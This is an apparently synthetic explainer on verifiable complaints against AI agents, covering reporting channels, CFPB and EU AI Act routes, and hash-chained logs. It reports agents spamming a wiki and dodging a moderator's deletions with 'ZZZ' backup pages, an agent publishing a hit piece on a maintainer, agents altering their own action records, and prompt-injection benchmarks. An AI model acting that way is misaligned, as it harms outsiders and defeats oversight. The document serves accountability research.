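# Verifiable complaints by people harmed by AI agents

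## How AI agents harm outsiders, and what makes a complaint verifiable

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. The developer builds the AI model inside the agent. The provider, often the same company, offers the agent as a service. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the user gives it tasks. One person or company can fill several of these roles. Anyone else the agent's actions affect is a third party, such as the owner of a website it visits, the recipient of an email it sends or a person it writes about.

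A user whose agent misbehaves has an account with the provider, terms of service to point to and usually a support address. A third party normally has none of these, and may not know which company to write to or whether a company is involved. Two incidents from 2026 illustrate this problem. One involved agents belonging to a large company, which eventually acknowledged them, and the other involved an agent whose owner has never given a name.

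### The DSEwiki incident

DSEwiki (DeutschesSoftwareEntwicklerWiki) is a German-language site for programmers whose pages any visitor could edit. It dates from 2001 and runs on a wiki service that Helmut Leitner operates in Graz, Austria, although most of the press placed it in Germany (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*). By 2026 it was hardly edited, with about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

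On 24 May, agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began posting on DSEwiki. They were working through timed research tasks and used the wiki as a message board, where earlier agents left answers for later ones. They wrote about 18,000 posts in all, some 17,000 of them on DSEwiki under more than 3,700 names and the rest on a handful of other open sites.

On 2 June a moderator noticed what looked like spam. Two weeks later the agents were making thousands of edits a week. Business Today (2026) reported that for six weeks the moderator spent part of every evening deleting pages one by one, which took tens of hours. On 19 June the agents began to create backup pages with names starting in "ZZZ", having noticed that the deletions ran in alphabetical order. Over the next few days the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. The edits stopped on 22 June, and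 the clean-up took another five weeks. By Cornelißen's count the agents had created some 4,584 pages, on a site where people had written 2,640 in 25 years. They had also replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and each time someone restored it. Since 4 September anyone who wants to edit DSEwiki has had to ask Leitner for a password.

The moderator could have put a good deal of this into a complaint in June. The posts were in plain view, with their times and user names, and other people could have checked them, because the wiki kept an edit history. Researchers later rebuilt the deleted pages from that history and published them. (The figure that an outsider can confirm is lower than the one in the headlines. The published data set holds 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DSEwiki.)

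It was unclear who was behind the posts. About half of the names alluded to OpenAI, but anybody can sign as "OpenAIResearcher" on an open wiki. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. The moderator could have written to Microsoft about the addresses or to OpenAI about the names, but would have been asking either company to search its own logs based on a stranger's complaint about spam.

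Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd made the connection, rather than the moderator or OpenAI. They found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers inferred that agents wrote the posts because the posts appeared so quickly and their writers fixated on the sort of technical question that AI companies use to train and test models. Their best evidence of OpenAI's involvement was that visitors from its own network in San Francisco, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and the editing ended the next day.

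That is persuasive, but it was still inference until OpenAI confirmed it. A company spokesperson at first told Reuters that OpenAI could not respond to a report it had not seen. On 5 September, 95 days after the moderator's first sighting, OpenAI acknowledged the episode, admitted that it had not disclosed it publicly, and promised rules for disclosing such incidents in future. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, while they were dealing with the July intrusion by other agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the researchers were right about the visits of 21 June, some employees had known for more than ten weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a formal report from OpenAI itself, but would not say when it had arrived.

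In this case OpenAI was testing its own agents, so it was the developer, deployer and user. Anyone who traced the agents to OpenAI therefore also knew who was responsible for them.

### The Shambaugh case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded at the time that the proposal looked AI-generated, that Shambaugh closed it, and that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. Shambaugh explained in the second of four posts about the affair (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*) that he had also written up the problem as an exercise for newcomers, and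 had spent longer on the write-up than the fix would have taken him.

The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a private person run a language model around the clock through its own accounts. The makers of such software don't fit any of the usual roles well, because they neither built the models nor ran this agent as a service. An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a plain-English "soul" file that both the agent and the person running it can edit.

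Shambaugh could see the account, the code proposal and a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name, but not who had set up the agent, what instructions it had, or which company's model had produced the text. Using a method that a reader sent him, he extracted the account's public activity from GitHub and found that it had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hostile post went up eight hours into that period. He put the data online for others to examine.

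Shambaugh had no one to send a complaint to, so he publicly asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would survive. About a week after the post, an operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's summary, the operator said they had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and they apologised. In the text that Shambaugh reprinted, one of the denials is missing its "not" and reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is almost certainly a slip, but there is little evidence apart from the operator's own word to confirm that.

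Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. This worked better than the DSEwiki moderator's deletion of pages, but it depended on the operator choosing to come forward.

### Four things a complaint may need to establish

A verifiable complaint is one with evidence that someone other than the complainant can check. This is less than proof that the complaint is right, because a check can succeed on one point and get nowhere on the next. Four points may matter:

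- that the record is unaltered, so that the logs, messages or screenshots are the same now as when someone made them;
- that a particular agent acted, and not a person or some other agent;
- that someone answers for that agent;
- that the harm occurred, and that the agent's act caused it.

A record is tamper-evident if anyone who examines it can detect a later change. Attribution means establishing both which agent acted and who is responsible for it. It is often possible to establish one without the other, as in the Shambaugh case.

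If GitHub had cryptographically sealed every event in that case as it happened, nobody, including GitHub, could have altered an entry without detection. An outsider could then be certain that crabby-rathbun had proposed a code change, that Shambaugh had closed it, and that the account had replied with a link to the post. But nobody disputed those events, so the record would not have resolved any of the actual disagreements in the case.

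Commenters argued for weeks over whether an agent had really done this. Shambaugh, the injured party, guessed that there was a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered the post or watched it happen and approved, and a 5% chance that a person had been pretending to be an agent. His evidence for the agent's independence was the 59 hours, the long posts published faster than a person could have researched them, and small differences in style between the agent's prose and the operator's, including the shape of the apostrophes. His evidence against it was the operator's anonymity, the six days of silence, the operator's ability to send messages throughout, and the lack of any log of what happened outside GitHub.

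He gave some weight to the match between the soul file in the operator's statement and the version in a post by the agent. The match deserves little weight, because the operator controlled the agent's blog and could have published both copies. A tamper-evident copy would have shown that the file had not changed since publication, but not whether the agent was running on it when it wrote about Shambaugh.

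The execution trace, a record of the agent's actions such as its tool calls, their inputs and their results, could have settled the question. It was presumably on the operator's virtual machine, with fragments at the model companies. The operator claimed to have switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh could not produce the trace himself and did not know which companies to ask for it.

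A complete trace would also not have told Shambaugh who was responsible for the agent. He expected that impostors might claim it, so he proposed that any claimant send him a unique key privately and then publish the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have proved only that the claimant controlled the account. The operator eventually made an anonymous statement, which MIT Technology Review judged genuine because its author had access to the agent's GitHub account, according to Metodo Viral. The author did not reply to the magazine. Shambaugh had found some clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he did not want to start a witch hunt. A court or regulator would therefore still have had nobody to write to, even though a person controlled the agent.

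Harm and its cause are hard to verify for different reasons. The clearest evidence of damage to Shambaugh's reputation is his estimate that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This is an informal count of the comments he happened to read, and it indicates how many strangers the post persuaded, not whether he lost a job or a friend. He also judged that his quick public reply had worked, "for now", so part of the harm was the hours he spent preventing worse damage.

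Then the news site Ars Technica published an article about the affair with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. The site withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The article would not have existed without MJ Rathbun's post. But a different AI system made up the quotations, and the journalist using it failed to check them, so it would be odd to hold the agent's operator responsible for them.

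At DSEwiki, by contrast, the harm was easy to count in pages affected and evenings lost, and the edit history tied it directly to the posts. But in June the moderator could not prove who was behind them, and only OpenAI's acknowledgement settled the question. Even with an agreed record of what happened, there was disagreement about what to call it. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

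### Redress and warning

How much of this a person has to establish depends on what they want. A report is any account of an agent's harmful or suspicious conduct, whoever sends it. A complaint is a report by an affected person that asks for a response, and a claim is a complaint that asks for compensation. The Nightingale researchers, whom the agents had not harmed, published a report. Shambaugh's posts were a report that became a complaint once he asked the operator to switch the agent off. He made no claim in them, and it is hard to see whom he could have made one against. Leitner's notice on the front page of DSEwiki was barely a report. It mentioned the agents to explain the new password to the few people likely to visit.

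A channel for any of these can provide redress to the person who writes in, such as a correction, a deletion, an apology or money, or it can warn a developer, a regulator or the public that agents are doing something they should not. Redress requires attribution, because someone has to answer the complaint, and if money is at stake it also requires proof of harm and cause. A warning can be useful with much less evidence. Shambaugh argued that it hardly mattered whether the operator had ordered the post, because either way targeted harassment had become easy and untraceable. That is right as a warning, but whether the operator ordered the post could be the main issue in a claim against them.

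Public catalogues of AI incidents use the lighter standard. Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database. Its *DSEWiki* page lists the wiki as a party harmed by the agents, and its *Report 6894* (2026) page files one of Shambaugh's posts under the incident it describes. The editors put "reportedly" in one incident's title and "allegedly" in the other's, which is enough for a catalogue, but Leitner and Shambaugh get nothing from the listings.

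Complaints also become more useful as warnings when there are many of them, which is not the case for redress. Within a week of the Reuters story, researchers had found traces of the same agents on more than 20 other sites, including the link shorteners of several universities and RubyGems, a directory of software packages (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Agenten*). Reuters called the behaviour "closer to spam" than to hacking, and the owner of any one of those sites might reasonably have deleted the mess and moved on. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and loaded its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stressed that there too the site's operator, not OpenAI, discovered the activity.

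Aggregation, the analysis of many reports together to find a pattern that no single report shows, could in principle connect such sightings. It requires triage, or sorting incoming reports by credibility and urgency. It is also open to abuse through coordinated reporting, where many people file by arrangement, or one source poses as many, to create a false impression. A channel that accepts only complete and proven claims would have turned the DSEwiki moderator away in June, but a channel that accepts every report needs some way to tell that moderator from a prankster.

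There are four broad views on who should be able to complain, with what evidence and to whom. Supporters of open reporting want anyone affected to be able to complain, with or without proof, to a body that triages complaints and looks for patterns. Supporters of cryptographic proof want claims to rest on records that a third party can check without trusting the complainant or the company. Supporters of expert disclosure want skilled outsiders to investigate and to report through a vulnerability disclosure program, a published procedure for reporting security flaws to the organisation that can fix them. They also want these outsiders to have a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith reporters from legal action. Supporters of reporting by companies and insiders want to give the duty to report to the developers, providers and deployers who hold the execution traces,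 and to the employees who can read them.

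## The case for letting anyone affected report

One argument for open reporting is that people harmed by an AI agent may not have the evidence to prove whose agent it was. In June 2026 the DSEwiki moderator had the times, user names and text of thousands of posts, but only OpenAI had the logs that could tie them to its agents. If complainants had to prove whose agent harmed them first, the moderator would have needed those logs just to file a complaint. With an open channel, the affected person gives a time, a place and a description, and the company that may be responsible searches its own records.

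A low standard of proof is easier to defend when a single report has few consequences. It would be unjust to fine a company on a stranger's word, but asking it to check whether its agents visited a certain website does little harm if they didn't. Supporters of open reporting can therefore accept weak evidence for filing a report and still require strong evidence for a penalty. Reports with little detail also become more useful when there are many of them. Three-line reports of odd posts from each of the other sites that OpenAI's agents visited might have exposed the pattern well before late August.

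*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents whose effects are spread thinly over many people, and that such incidents become known only if those people report them.

### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of how such a channel could work. It starts with three parties. The evaluated system is the AI product the reports are about. The affected population is everyone who may report on it. The administrator is the organisation that collects the reports and decides which system and which people the channel covers.

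People affected by the system report specific experiences whenever they think something has gone wrong. The administrator combines these reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts when the combined reports meet a certain condition. This might be the result of a formal statistical test or a person's judgement about a cluster of similar complaints.

One of their examples is a hypothetical channel for loan applicants at a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets credit. Without requiring proof, a nonprofit asks applicants for their demographic details and whether they believe the bank discriminated against them. If it finds that the bank turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others, it starts gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Another example is a hospital system whose clinicians use an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments.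 The clinicians report the scribe's mistakes and attach its text and their edits. If the errors cluster around, say, medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the supplier.

In both examples, only a pattern of reports triggers action. This works much better for warnings than for redress. Shambaugh's account of the post attacking him would have counted as one report about one agent, and if the channel worked only this way, he would have been entitled to nothing until others reported similar experiences.

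Dai and colleagues know of no public channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The AI Incident Database does not qualify because it mostly collects news events involving any AI system, and people can do little with those beyond counting them by type and severity. Schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws usually deal with each flaw separately.

The closest real example arose by accident on social media. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained online that it had become sycophantic, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. About a week later OpenAI withdrew the update. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter roughly aggregated the complaints by showing how many people had the same problem. Around the same time, Reddit threads described people who had fallen into "spiritual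 delusions" after long conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI took no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Reddit aggregates complaints less well, but they concede that the delusions were also a harder problem, which OpenAI could not fix by restoring an earlier version. Because the two cases differ in both aggregation and difficulty, it's impossible to tell how much aggregation mattered.

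The comparison shows that social media leaves out people whose complaints are neither funny nor alarming. Sycophantic answers were funny or alarming, and any user could post one. The moderator's long clean-up of spam at DSEwiki, which hardly anyone edits, attracted no attention.

### Who should run the channel

A developer that collects reports about its own system has the best information. It knows when it changed a model, it can pull more data to put a report in context, and it can fix the fault. But it can also define the reporting channel narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI knew about the wiki for weeks before the press exposed it.

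A client organisation, such as the hospital with the scribe, knows how its people use the system and can change that use. It cannot repair the product, but the supplier has reason to listen to a paying customer. Having the client collect reports works less well when the harm is to third parties. The hospital collects reports from its own staff about another company's product, whereas a company whose agent had harassed a stranger would be collecting complaints about its own conduct. It would have the agent's instructions and could switch the agent off, but it would have much the same reasons as a developer to ignore the complaints.

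An independent administrator, such as a regulator or a nonprofit, has almost no information beyond the reports and cannot change the system, so it has to rely on the press or the law for leverage. Dai and colleagues describe mixed results. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to gather reports about YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the reports had led it to change its algorithm. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, helped drivers organise and led to legislation. Funding is also a difficulty, because many independent audits depend on foundations and projects often disappear when the money runs out.

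Sites where agents turn up don't fit neatly into this scheme. GitHub was independent in that it neither built nor deployed MJ Rathbun, but it had the account's records and could suspend the account. The Wikimedia Foundation was in a similar position when it traced agents across its own wikis. Site operators like these could be well placed to collect reports, though each sees only its own site.

An independent body looks like the best place to start for someone in the moderator's position, because the moderator did not know which developer to approach. But the body would need the legal power to make developers search their logs, or it would know little more than the moderator did.

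### Consent of the governed

Dai and colleagues also make a moral argument. Much research on "democratic" AI asks the public for input before a developer releases a system, for example on what rules a model should follow. They liken this to an election and argue that democracy requires more than elections. A government needs the consent of the governed for as long as it governs, so citizens must be able to object to its actions and ultimately withdraw their consent. By analogy, people who deal with a deployed AI system should be able to raise problems with it together, and what they say should affect what happens next. The argument is partly practical, since operators cannot fully understand how their system behaves without hearing from these people, and partly about what operators owe them.

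The argument is easiest to apply to users. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can stop using it, which is a crude way of withdrawing consent, and a reporting channel offers a better one. The moderator of DSEwiki never consented to dealing with the agents and could stop dealing with them only by closing the site to the public, which Leitner eventually did. In this respect, outsiders need the channel more than users do.

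But the analogy with citizenship fits third parties less well. A third party is more like someone who lives downriver from another country's dam. That person isn't part of the public whose consent keeps that country's government in office, and a complaint form wouldn't change that. Some democratic theorists would answer that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, which would make the moderator part of the relevant public. Even without a theory of democracy, the moderator can make the simpler claim that anyone who imposes burdens on strangers owes them a hearing and perhaps a remedy. Aggregating complaints isn't enough to satisfy this claim, because it is a claim to have one's own case answered.

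If consent is the basis for the channel, it also seems wrong to let the administrator decide whose reports count. Dai and colleagues list several possible affected populations: users alone, users and the people close to them, or users and the non-users whom the system affects, such as patients whose doctors use an AI tool. A hospital knows who its patients are and can give each a leaflet on how to report, but nobody can list the open wikis that an agent may visit next month. A channel for third parties would have to accept reports from people no one had thought of, and its operators would have to find a way to tell them about it.

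### A hotline run by state attorneys general

Kevin Frazier, who heads a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has proposed an online portal where consumers can describe their experiences with AI companies and tools (*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, 2026). State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in the United States, would run it, giving the portal an independent administrator with legal powers. Ideally all 50 states would share one portal, possibly through the attorneys general's national association, and pass what they learned to legislatures and AI companies. The attorneys general could also act on the reports by issuing guidance and bringing enforcement actions.

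Unusually, the proposed hotline would ask for neutral and positive accounts as well as complaints. Frazier worries that striking anecdotes lead to bad law, and he wants officials to learn how people actually use AI and with what results. He thinks the accounts might show, for instance, that existing laws already cover most of the problems, or that incidents in the news are rarer than they seem. He accepts that the people who write in may not be typical of the public.

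Positive accounts would help a little with this. Four hundred complaints about a product suggest a bigger problem if there are fifty satisfied accounts than if there are fifty thousand. But the satisfied customers would also have chosen to write in, so the comparison wouldn't give a rate of harm. It would work even less well for third parties, who often don't know when they have met a harmless agent. Neutral accounts could still be useful where agents are easy to spot. If other software maintainers had reported that an agent offered them code and went away when they refused it, officials could have compared those accounts with Shambaugh's experience.

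Frazier wants a separate hotline, not an extra category on an existing one, so that people know where to go and reports reach the right officials quickly. He would keep personal information out of published summaries and vet submissions to reduce fakes. He does not explain how and says such details are no reason to delay, but the vetting would determine how open the hotline is. He also writes throughout about consumers, and neither Shambaugh nor the DSEwiki moderator was a consumer of the agent that caused the trouble. An attorney general setting up the hotline would have to decide whether to accept reports from people like them.

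### How CFPB complaints work

The main working model for an open channel is the complaint program of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer finance law. Congress directed the CFPB to collect, monitor and get responses to complaints. Since 2011 it has sought responses from more than 6,100 companies, according to its *Consumer complaint program*. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before.

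CFPB's *Your company's role in the complaint process* describes the process from the company's side, and CFPB's *Submit a complaint* (2021) from the consumer's:

1. The consumer describes the problem online or by phone and names the company.
2. The bureau checks that the complaint is complete and sends it to the company through a secure portal, in most cases on the day it arrives.
3. The company has 15 calendar days to respond, or up to 60 if it needs longer for a final answer. It has to describe what it has done, attach the relevant correspondence and list any further steps. It can also tell the bureau that it is unable to respond.
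4. The bureau publishes an entry in a public database once the company has responded and confirmed that it had a commercial relationship with the consumer, or after 15 days, whichever comes first.
5. The consumer can read the company's response and has 60 days to give feedback, which the bureau shares with the company.

The consumer never has to prove the allegation, and the bureau does not decide who is right. The company checks whether the person is a customer. Scott Pluta, who used to run the bureau's complaint office, emphasizes this check in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026). The bureau used to publish consumers' own accounts with their consent. According to Pluta, it published an account only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer, which made the accounts better verified than reviews on Amazon or Yelp. The comparison is fair, but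 the check confirmed only that the writer was a customer, and a customer can still be mistaken about what the bank did.

Dai and colleagues contrast their proposal with the CFPB's system, which they say concentrates on settling individual complaints. According to the CFPB, it also searches the text of complaints for new trends and statistical anomalies, compares groups of complaints about the same company, and shares its data with other agencies. This makes the contrast somewhat weaker, but it still holds in one respect, because the CFPB's description of this work includes no threshold at which a pattern obliges it to act.

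In 2026 the bureau made the channel less open. In June the CFPB announced that complainants who create an online account must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and that third parties who help with a complaint must disclose their involvement. It also began requiring people to attest that their complaints are truthful, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. On 14 August it stopped publishing consumers' descriptions of what happened to them, on the grounds that they were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative. It still collects complaints and forwards them to companies, but outsiders can no longer look for patterns in new descriptions. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, wrote that he had repeatedly used the published descriptions as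 a reporter at ProPublica.

A similar process for AI agents would need a different check in the third step, since a third party has no commercial relationship to confirm. The developer could instead confirm from its logs that one of its agents had visited a given web address at a given time. This might have worked at DSEwiki. About half of the user names alluded to OpenAI, which was reason enough to ask OpenAI first. If the moderator had complained on 2 June and the body had forwarded the complaint that day, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 17 June, two days before the agents began making backup pages. OpenAI did not acknowledge the episode until 5 September.

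It would have done less for Shambaugh. He had no obvious place to send his complaint, and the operator claimed to have used models from several companies. The body could have asked each company to search for the text of the post. A company that found it might have been able to identify the customer, who could then have had 15 days to reply.

### The right to complain under the EU AI Act

The public already has two legal routes for reporting AI harms, both open to people who have never used the system. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. The complainant does not have to be a customer or have suffered harm, and the authority must take the complaint into account in its work.

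The right took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, too late for the moderator in June. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July to amend the Act, left the right in place, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows. But it changed who receives many complaints. The European Commission's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A complaint about an agent that OpenAI built on its own model would normally go to the AI Office, and one about an OpenClaw agent running on somebody else's model to a national authority.

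According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the AI Office takes complaints through an online form. Complainants must give their names and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. They receive a reference number, and the office tells them if the matter is outside its remit. The CFPB gives companies 15 days to answer a complaint, but Article 85 sets no comparable deadline.

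The greater obstacle is that the complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and an agent can cause a lot of harm without any breach. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily "high-risk", and that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

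The rules most relevant to DSEwiki are probably Articles 53 to 55, which require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The public complaint form excludes breaches of these articles. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* describes a separate channel for such complaints, but it is open only to companies that build their own AI systems on another developer's model, so the owner of a wiki in Graz cannot use it.

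### California's public reporting route

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It mainly regulates developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, but it also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report a "critical safety incident". Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, why the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a frontier model. By May 2026, the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offered the public a portal for confidential reports.

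These are modest demands, and none of them calls for logs or other technical evidence. The restriction lies in what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
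- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

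The Shambaugh case does not come close to meeting this definition, so Shambaugh could not have explained in a report why it qualified. Nobody suggested that anyone had tampered with a model's weights, and damage to one man's reputation is not a catastrophe. The operator had arguably lost control of the agent, but the post caused no bodily injury. If a reader of the post had assaulted him, Shambaugh would still have had to show that the loss of control caused the injury. There is also no sign that the agent deceived the company whose model it was running on. Shambaugh didn't know which company that was, so he could not have said whether a frontier model was involved.

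The DSEwiki incident doesn't fit the definition much better. The agents used backup pages to get around a volunteer moderator, but the definition concerns deception of the developer. If the agents had also deceived OpenAI, only OpenAI could have known.

Even if a report qualifies, the person who filed it may never see a result. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition of a critical safety incident.

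## The case for claims backed by cryptographic proof

An open channel depends on the accused company to search its own records and report honestly what it finds. If OpenAI had told the DSEwiki moderator in June that none of its agents had visited the site, the moderator could not have shown otherwise. Supporters of cryptographic proof want complaints to include evidence that the accused company cannot alter and that others can check without relying on anyone's word.

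*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) makes the case for cryptographic proof in claims by an agent's own users. Currently, a user whose agent causes damage has to wait for someone at the company to review the complaint. Compensation may not reflect the size of the loss, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. The user may also need evidence from logs held by the provider, the opposing party in the dispute. Even an honest provider's logs may be wrong, because AI agents have sometimes altered the records of their own actions.

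### How a log can reveal a change

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code called a hash. The same record always produces the same hash, and with a good function, nobody can in practice find a different record with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new record and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every record in the log.

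In a toy version, an email assistant keeps three records: how many messages it read, how many it sent and how many it deleted. Each record's hash comes from adding its number to the previous hash (starting from 0), multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits.

| Record | Original number | Original hash | Altered number | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Messages read | 12 | 444 | 12 | 444 |
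| 2. Messages sent | 4 | 576 | 1 | 465 |
| 3. Messages deleted | 30 | 422 | 30 | 315 |

Suppose the user complains that the assistant sent four emails, and the provider changes the second record from 4 to 1. The last hash then changes from 422 to 315, even though the third record is the same. Anyone who wrote down 422 before the change can rerun the calculation on the provider's log and discover that someone has altered it, even if they never saw the original.

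The toy rule is too weak for real use, because a provider that also changed the third record from 30 to 141 would get 422 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find substitute records that give the same result.

If the provider has the only copy of the last hash, it can change the second record, recalculate the later hashes and present 315 as the original. A digital signature helps prevent this. The provider signs 422 with a private key that only it holds, and gives the signed number to the user. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the provider can't plausibly claim later that the number was 315. The provider can also post 422 to an append-only log, such as a blockchain, which is a public list where others can detect if anyone changes or removes an entry.

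### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues combine these tools with a deposit of money, so that a user who proves a broken promise gets paid automatically. Their running example is an email assistant whose provider promises that it will write only to people on a fixed list:

1. The provider turns the promise into a rule that a computer can apply. In the example, the list contains only alice@example.com, and any recorded email to another address breaks the promise. The provider sets a payout of, say, 0.1 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and puts a reserve of 1 ether into a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract stores hashes of the rule and the list, so the provider can't quietly add a name later.
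2. When a user starts a session, the provider registers the session, the user's payment address and a public key for checking signatures.
3. Software inside the agent records each tool call, with its inputs and result, and each permission that the user gives. After every record it sends the user a signed checkpoint, which contains the number of records so far and a hash that covers them all. It also posts hashes to the blockchain, by default after ten records or thirty seconds. The execution trace itself stays with the provider, because it may contain private data.
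4. A user who believes that the assistant has written to someone else files a challenge with the latest checkpoint and a deposit, which discourages unfounded claims but also shuts out some honest users.
5. The provider has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, who checks it against the checkpoint and the hashes on the blockchain and then applies the rule.
6. If the trace contains an email to anyone but Alice, the contract pays the user 0.1 ether and returns the deposit. If it doesn't, the provider receives the deposit.

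If the provider fails to produce the trace, or produces one that does not match the hashes, the user gets the same payout as if the verifier had found a violation. The provider therefore gains nothing by deleting a trace that shows a violation. Hua and colleagues point out that a payout does not prove the agent broke its promise, because a provider that loses a trace in a server crash also has to pay.

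The checkpoints use a stronger version of the toy chain. If *H* is the hash function, *Tₙ* is the nth record and ‖ means joining two pieces of data together, the hash after record n is

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(Tₙ))*.

A provider might try to avoid this by letting the agent act without recording the action. To prevent that, the software also signs a checkpoint before each tool call, and the call goes ahead only once the user's program has stored the checkpoint.

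In tests on a live blockchain, Hua and colleagues filed 16 challenges. Two concerned a file that the agent had written outside its permitted folder. The provider had deleted the record before posting any public hashes, so the hashes did not help either challenge. The challenge with a signed checkpoint succeeded, and the one without a checkpoint failed.

The system does less to match compensation to the loss. The provider chooses the payout in advance, and each session can produce only one payout per promise. A user whose assistant sent 500 confidential emails to strangers would receive the same 0.1 ether as a user whose assistant sent one. The reserve in the example also covers only ten payouts. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could deliberately trigger violations in its own sessions and take the money back before real users claim it, although everyone could see that the reserve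 was empty.

### How many violations the system catches

Hua and colleagues tested the rules on three existing benchmarks. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, and the researchers counted each successful attack as a violation. In τ³-bench, agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy, and in ClawsBench, agents do office tasks in simulated workplace services. For the last two benchmarks, three language models labelled the violations by majority vote.

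They then repeated the analysis for τ³-bench and ClawsBench with structured records, which put information such as a customer's consent into a fixed format instead of leaving it in the conversation.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | 399 (carried over) |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
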